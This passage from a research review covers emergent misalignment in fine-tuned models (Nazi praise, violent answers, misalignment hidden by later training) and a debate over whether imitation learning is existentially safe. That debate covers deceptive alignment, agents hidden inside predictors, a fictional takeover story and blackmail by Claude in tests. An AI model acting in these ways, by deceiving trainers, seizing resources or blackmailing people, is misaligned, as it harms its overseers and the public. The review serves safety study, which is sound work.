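These results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil persona, but they don't rule out a persona that is more active in some contexts than others. The correlation with distance is also hard to interpret for the three advice datasets, because open-ended prompts tended to be closer to that data and also leave more room for a harmful answer. Distance predicts where the harm will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on code with security holes would lead a model to praise Nazis.

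The persona a model adopts in emergent misalignment may be more than an act. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that training a model to play a character barely changes what it internally represents as true, whereas emergent misalignment changes those representations broadly.

### How general is it?

Wang and colleagues produced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found it much less dependable with insecure code in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and had them finish neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person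 with a gun after training on insecure code.

Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both of their training runs on insecure code. Both were among the largest models. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

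Early stopping does not always prevent the effects from spreading. Training on bad medical advice affected all 12 models, and no stopping point avoided the problem while keeping 90% of what they had learned. Some of this may not be spread in the full sense, since the test questions were about harm and safety, which is close to what models learn from reckless medical advice.

The kind of demonstration seems to matter too. Most of these experiments used examples written by other models. Wang and colleagues found much less spread from natural human data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that human-written documents didn't reliably cause spread, whereas artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. So a few bad habits among human demonstrators won't necessarily corrupt everything a model does.

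A single misalignment rate can also hide a lot. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, excessive agreement and dangerous content. They left out test questions from the subject of the fine-tuning. Their score is

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

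so a rise in deception from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code scored zero on those questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between model size and the effect, though none of their models was as large as the two that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently affected. The two newest models changed least, with averages of 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. That may be progress, but the fine-tuning method left much of the Qwen model's unusual architecture untouched, and each model was fine-tuned only once on each dataset.

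### Misalignment that good examples hide

One way to try to repair a misaligned model is to train it on more good examples. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similarly quick recovery after training on bad financial advice, but it depended largely on the good answers being longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, further training on bad advice could misalign the recovered model again.

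In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues found that a repaired model could still misbehave in contexts resembling the faulty data it was first trained on. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat answers, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

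Mixing good and bad examples left a much bigger problem. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples, the model looked fine on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked for a Python string. Another model learned from harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

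In the teaching control, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. An innocent reason for the request evidently reduces the spread of misalignment, but some may still appear in settings like the one where the reason was given.

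This complicates inoculation prompting, which uses the idea behind the teaching control as a remedy by adding a training instruction that makes the bad behaviour expected. In one test, Dubiński and colleagues used an instruction to be a malicious assistant. The trained model could then misbehave when told to be truth-seeking, although the same instruction did not make the original model misbehave. Training on the model's own answers, or including written reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

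### Predicting how far it will spread

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predict the amount of spread from how well the model has learned the bad behaviour in its training subject. Their relationship is

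Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α is −1 and β is 0.7, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 16% of the time. If its medical rate rose to 84%, its do-it-yourself rate would rise to about 38%.

For each pair of subjects, five models from several families fell close to the same line relating spread to learning. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. Training only the last three layers made the line shallower for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of subjects, so the behaviour spread less for the same amount of learning once the model had learned it well. Training only those layers made little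 difference to excessive agreement, which spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

The predictions were less accurate for a model left out of the calculation, accounting for a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in excessive agreement. All the subjects were also kinds of advice, so they were much more closely related than Python code and praise for Nazis. α and β have to come from earlier measurements on the same pair of subjects, so developers can't use the method to predict problems in a subject that nobody has thought to test.

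## Whether a highly capable imitator of humans would be dangerous

The worst outcomes described so far are road deaths, blackmail and sabotage. Some researchers think that a capable enough system trained to imitate people could do far worse, possibly even cause human extinction. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who worry that other kinds of AI could cause extinction, argue that this kind probably wouldn't.

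### The case for safety

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), the disaster in question is a narrow one. The imitator gains total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then causes or allows extinction. The argument runs like this:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
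3. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. So an advanced imitator very probably won't cause extinction in this way.

Cohen and Hutter think the burden of proof is on those who expect a highly capable imitator of humans to cause extinction. Training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a person, so anyone who predicts that outcome should argue every step carefully.

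Before the paper was published, Grilo (2024) shared a preprint under the same title on a discussion forum. One reader objected that nobody has ever controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, so history provides very little evidence of what a person would do with that ability. The reader still expected imitators to be safe, but only because they would be fairly weak, and thought it unwise to rely on that weakness in the long run. Grilo replied that most people stop wanting more at some point, so that someone with $10 million will rarely take big risks to get $10 trillion, and that a good imitator would share that lack of ambition.

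The objection weakens the first premise but not the second, since most people who would happily seize power wouldn't want everyone dead. Even if only one adult in a million would accept extinction, though, that is several thousand people, and a model trained on everybody's writing learns to predict them too. The argument is stronger for an imitator of one decent person than for a model that can imitate anyone.

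### How close the imitation has to be

The fourth premise depends on what it means to imitate well. Behaviour cloning penalises a model only for the probability it takes away from what people did. If a model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a disastrous action that no person would take, its average penalty rises by −ln(1 − 0.000001), or about 0.000001. That increase would be too small to notice, but over a billion conversations the action would occur about 1,000 times.

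Taking over the world would generally require a long series of coordinated actions, so an imitator is unlikely to do it through random errors. If each action were an independent accident with a one-in-a-million chance, three in a row would have a chance of one in a billion billion. The main worry is therefore that something could make the imitator depart systematically from human behaviour. The six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut each suggest a possible cause.

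### Learning to plan by copying planners

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that because people often decide by planning, a flexible model that favours simple explanations and copies human decisions well should learn something close to that planning process. It won't learn the process exactly. In Krueger's example, a person looks only a certain distance ahead, or wants only so much of something, and the AI learns the planning without the limit. The model might therefore plan towards something nobody wants, and a planner with almost any aim has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

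Suppose a shopkeeper plans only one year ahead. She now earns 1 unit a year. If she bought out all her competitors, she would earn nothing for two years and 10 units a year after that. Over one year, carrying on earns 1 unit and buying them out earns 0, so she carries on. Over ten years, the totals are 10 and 80, so a planner without her limit would buy them out. If the recordings only show her deciding which bread to stock, they fit both kinds of planner, and the unlimited one is simpler to describe because it has no limit to specify.

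Cohen and Hutter give a stronger version of this worry. An imitator might learn to "accomplish X" rather than "accomplish X as a human would", because the first is often a simpler idea. This would be dangerous because the surest way to accomplish almost anything is to take control of humanity first.

One argument is that recordings of human behaviour would rule out an imitator that plans without limit. No human, in any context, has ever taken over the world just to be sure a plan would succeed, and even a person who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner who would. People's recorded decisions might happen to look perfect in a few contexts, but a model that acted like an unlimited planner there and like a human everywhere else would be an overly complicated explanation of the recordings as a whole. People also couldn't assemble a dataset containing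 only perfect decisions, because they can't reliably recognise them.

To illustrate how fast this could work with invented numbers, suppose unlimited planning starts out a million times more plausible than human-like planning because it is simpler. Suppose also that each time the shopkeeper passes up a chance to expand, that choice is ten times as probable under human-like planning as under unlimited planning. After six such choices, the two are equally plausible, and after twelve, human-like planning is a million times more plausible.

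This is a convincing reply to the strong version of the argument, but two weaker versions survive it. The calculation describes an ideal predictor that weighs every explanation at once. In a separate online exchange about the post, Krueger called the point very good but pictured a neural network learning in leaps, discovering planning first and the human limits on it later. In between, there might be a dangerous period. (A network learning from a fixed set of recordings isn't acting on the world during that time, so the danger would mostly be to developers who stopped training too early or let the system act while it was still learning.)

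The recordings of human behaviour might also rule out superhuman planning but still allow the system to plan as a person would towards a slightly wrong aim, since the same actions fit many aims. This would be goal misgeneralisation in a system with roughly a person's abilities. A single such system would do about as much harm as a bad employee, rather than cause a catastrophe.

Krueger was quite uncertain how much any of this mattered, and listed reasons why it might not. The learner may lack information the human had, in which case the best way to fit the decisions might look nothing like planning. Mistakes in copying may be fairly harmless. Developers could also restrict themselves to models that can't plan.

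### A plan that nobody carries out

In January 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that anything that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself contain the ability to do so. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he adds that this ability needn't stop at the human level. For example, a person can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict that text, a model has to factor the product, which is much harder than multiplying the primes. Similarly, an actress who can predict which mistakes you will make isn't as error-prone as you are.

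This shows that training on human text can keep rewarding greater ability past the human level. As some of the post's readers pointed out, it doesn't show that any particular model will surpass that level.

Cohen and Hutter reply that being able to plan is different from acting on a plan. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions, and a description of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose that to predict someone's next email, an imitator works out which messages and payments would get a factory to build computers. The result is numbers in its memory, and no one has sent the messages or paid the factory. The routine's output would take effect directly only if the actions it chose between were changes to that same memory, and an imitator has no reason to plan such changes in order to predict people.

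The ability to plan is not enough by itself to cause a takeover. But developers routinely connect models to email accounts and other tools, so a plan that a model writes out can have real effects. Whether such a plan is dangerous depends on whose planning the model is imitating and what that person wants.

### An agent hidden in the predictor

Yudkowsky's older argument, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), was originally about a proposal to build a superintelligence that only answers questions, not about imitation. Although many people assume such a system would need no goals, Yudkowsky argues that it would need them to decide how to think, such as what information to look for and which approach to try.

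In the comments, a reader named Shane proposed a pure predictor with no goals, in effect a very advanced version of the file-compression program GZIP. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if it searched possible programs and found that the best predictor contained an unfriendly AI. Shane answered that the machine wouldn't run anything so open-ended, and conceded that it might then fall short of what Yudkowsky had in mind.

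Cohen and Hutter apply the argument to imitators. Suppose the part of the system that directs the system's attention has the goal of predicting people accurately, and could best achieve it by seizing the world's computers. They reply that this part would first have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. Those choices have only ever visibly affected a calculation that ends when the prediction is made. The hypothesis that they affect nothing else fits everything the part has experienced, and is simpler than the hypothesis that it is a component of a machine on Earth.

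Even if a good predictor of people already knows a lot about Earth, including the computers on it, that knowledge doesn't cover what would happen if the component chose differently, according to Cohen and Hutter. Connecting the component's possible choices to a model of Earth adds complexity and has never improved a prediction.

In 2019 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more patient hidden agent, in a scenario they called deceptive alignment. The agent has its own aim and realises that it is in training. It behaves as required during training to avoid being changed, then pursues its aim after release. They argued that this could happen but did not claim it was likely, and Cohen and Hutter point out that their examples came from reinforcement learning. Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to any kind of training.

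Cohen and Hutter's first answer is again about beliefs. An agent that is useful only for making the next prediction doesn't need to think of itself as living in a world that continues after the next training update. This argument seems weaker here than it was against the attention-directing part. A model of today's internet has to predict a lot of text about how companies train and release language models, so it would have much of the relevant knowledge, though it would still have to apply that knowledge to itself.

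Cohen and Hutter's second answer is that the agent couldn't protect itself. During training, its only useful contribution is to let the part of the network that predicts people operate, and as they put it, "A rock could do that." Training should therefore repurpose the agent's share of the network for something more useful, whatever the agent does. The argument is harder to make if the same parts of the network both predict people and contain the agent. They still expect the agent to fade, much as a network that can identify both pictures and music will lose its skill with music if training continues on pictures alone.

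They say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future systems are built. It may also depend on Krueger's question. If predicting people requires planning machinery, training will keep that machinery because the system constantly uses it, and only the aim attached to it would have to fade.

### Mistaking who produced the data

Christiano argued in 2016 about an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives shorter ones more weight. Some short programs describe whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might realise that predictors elsewhere use programs like the one that describes their universe. They could broadcast data that matches what one of these predictors has observed, then at a critical moment switch to data that serves their own interests. A predictor that gave enough weight to this possibility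 would output the self-serving data as its prediction.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. A program that picked from the same range of worlds directly would be shorter, because it wouldn't have to include the beings. If the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too.

Christiano has since argued that a long-lived civilisation could write its data in many conspicuous places at once, where a short program would find it more easily than it would find the readings of one camera on Earth. The two sides haven't settled this. But no one can build a predictor that examines every program, and Christiano claims only that the argument might apply to real systems.

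Gwern Branwen's argument comes from a short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). A system called HQU reads an old web page about Clippy, an AI that turns on its makers, and notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. It assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It then starts to act slightly more like Clippy, treats its own actions as further evidence that it is Clippy, and becomes more confident. The ambulance learner made the same mistake when it treated its first guess as evidence of which entrance was open.

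Branwen doesn't consider the story likely. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator would have little reason to see itself as a character unless someone gave it the opening of such a story. Even then, it would be predicting a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world. Anyone can write that a machine seized the power grid without gaining control of the grid.

This is a strong answer about extinction but a much weaker one about smaller harms, because human authors know how to write a blackmail email. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude committed blackmail in tests because it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. Neither Claude nor HQU is clean evidence about pure imitators. Claude had also been trained with reinforcement learning, and HQU is a reinforcement learner that finally acts because it expects an enormous reward.

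### Unfamiliar power, and thousands of copies

The error bounds for behaviour cloning don't cover situations unlike the recorded ones, and nobody has recorded a person with total control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter's second premise is a prediction about that situation. It's reasonable for humans, but an imitator wouldn't necessarily extend human behaviour in the same direction.

The same difficulty arises wherever the imitator can't quite do what the human did. Christiano writes in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how the system approximates an objective it can't fully meet. For instance, a model that can't write a valid proof might write an invalid one in the right style, or admit that it is stuck. Either response would resemble a mathematician's in some way. One fix is to have the system maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended ones. Christiano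 considers this sensible, but it brings back maximisation, whose problems imitation was supposed to avoid.

Even an exact imitation of a human could be dangerous. A comment on the post *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and an exact imitation would share this weakness. Running the imitation could create those circumstances. Ten thousand exact copies of one engineer, each working at 100 times human speed, would do a million years of engineering every year. Each copy might do only what the engineer would do in its situation, but no engineer has ever been in such a situation. A moderate desire for influence that is harmless in one person could matter a lot with that much labour behind it. The copies would also share all the engineer's blind spots, so they would be bad at catching each other's mistakes.

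Commenters on *Dreams of Friendliness* discussed whether people could live safely alongside a group of such AIs. The economist Robin Hanson argued that if AIs coordinated through institutions like ours, humans would benefit too, because it's hard to shut some people out of those institutions. Another commenter replied that kleptocracies shut people out all the time. Coordination that is difficult for humans might also be easy for minds that can copy themselves and go back to saved versions.

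Cohen and Hutter's second premise holds fairly well here, since a million copies of a decent person would presumably still not want everyone dead. The first premise is much less reassuring, because one reason no human has controlled humanity is that there is only one of each of us. Exact copies therefore look more likely to concentrate power than to cause extinction. Some people want to build them because they would be fast, and hope that imitations of trusted researchers could work on AI safety.

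### Why the argument doesn't cover current models

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which are trained to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible. They think these agents could cause extinction, and they ask regulators to restrict them without burdening imitators. The distinction is useful, but the leading models of 2026 are not pure imitators, because developers train them first by imitation and then extensively by reinforcement learning.

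The same two researchers made this point themselves. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents tied to a base model that only predicts. In its usual form, this training maximises

expected reward − β × average of ln(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model, and the average is over the actions the model in training takes. The second term is a penalty for doing things the base model considers unlikely, and β sets its weight.

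If the base model copied a trustworthy person perfectly, any action the person would never take would have zero probability under π₀, and the penalty for taking it would be infinite. But a predictor that has learned from limited data can't rule such actions out, especially in unfamiliar situations. If it gives one of them a probability of 1 in 1,000, a model that always takes that action incurs a penalty of only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, multiplied by β, which a large enough reward would outweigh. Lowering the probability to one in a million only doubles the penalty. Cohen and colleagues show that a tie to this kind of base model doesn't reliably control an advanced agent.

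One paper proposes a base model that asks for help when it is uncertain, much as the committee of driving policies stops the car when its members disagree. According to a summary of the paper, this method gives formal limits on how far the agent can stray from trusted behaviour, but so far it takes too much computation to use without approximations.

None of this shows that current models are dangerous. For example, reinforcement learning made OpenAI's health-trained model more honest about coding. But the argument for their safety can't be that they imitate humans, because part of their training rewards them for something else. By 2024, one reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* was already calling it an academic question what a model trained only to predict human text could do.

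A developer could still choose to rely on prediction alone. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think this could be safe and powerful if people choose carefully what they ask the model to predict, though they warn of "potentially fatal safety problems". One difficulty is that AI systems now write some of the text such a model would learn from. Cohen and Hutter's premises are about humans, so they offer no assurance about a model predicting what another AI would do.
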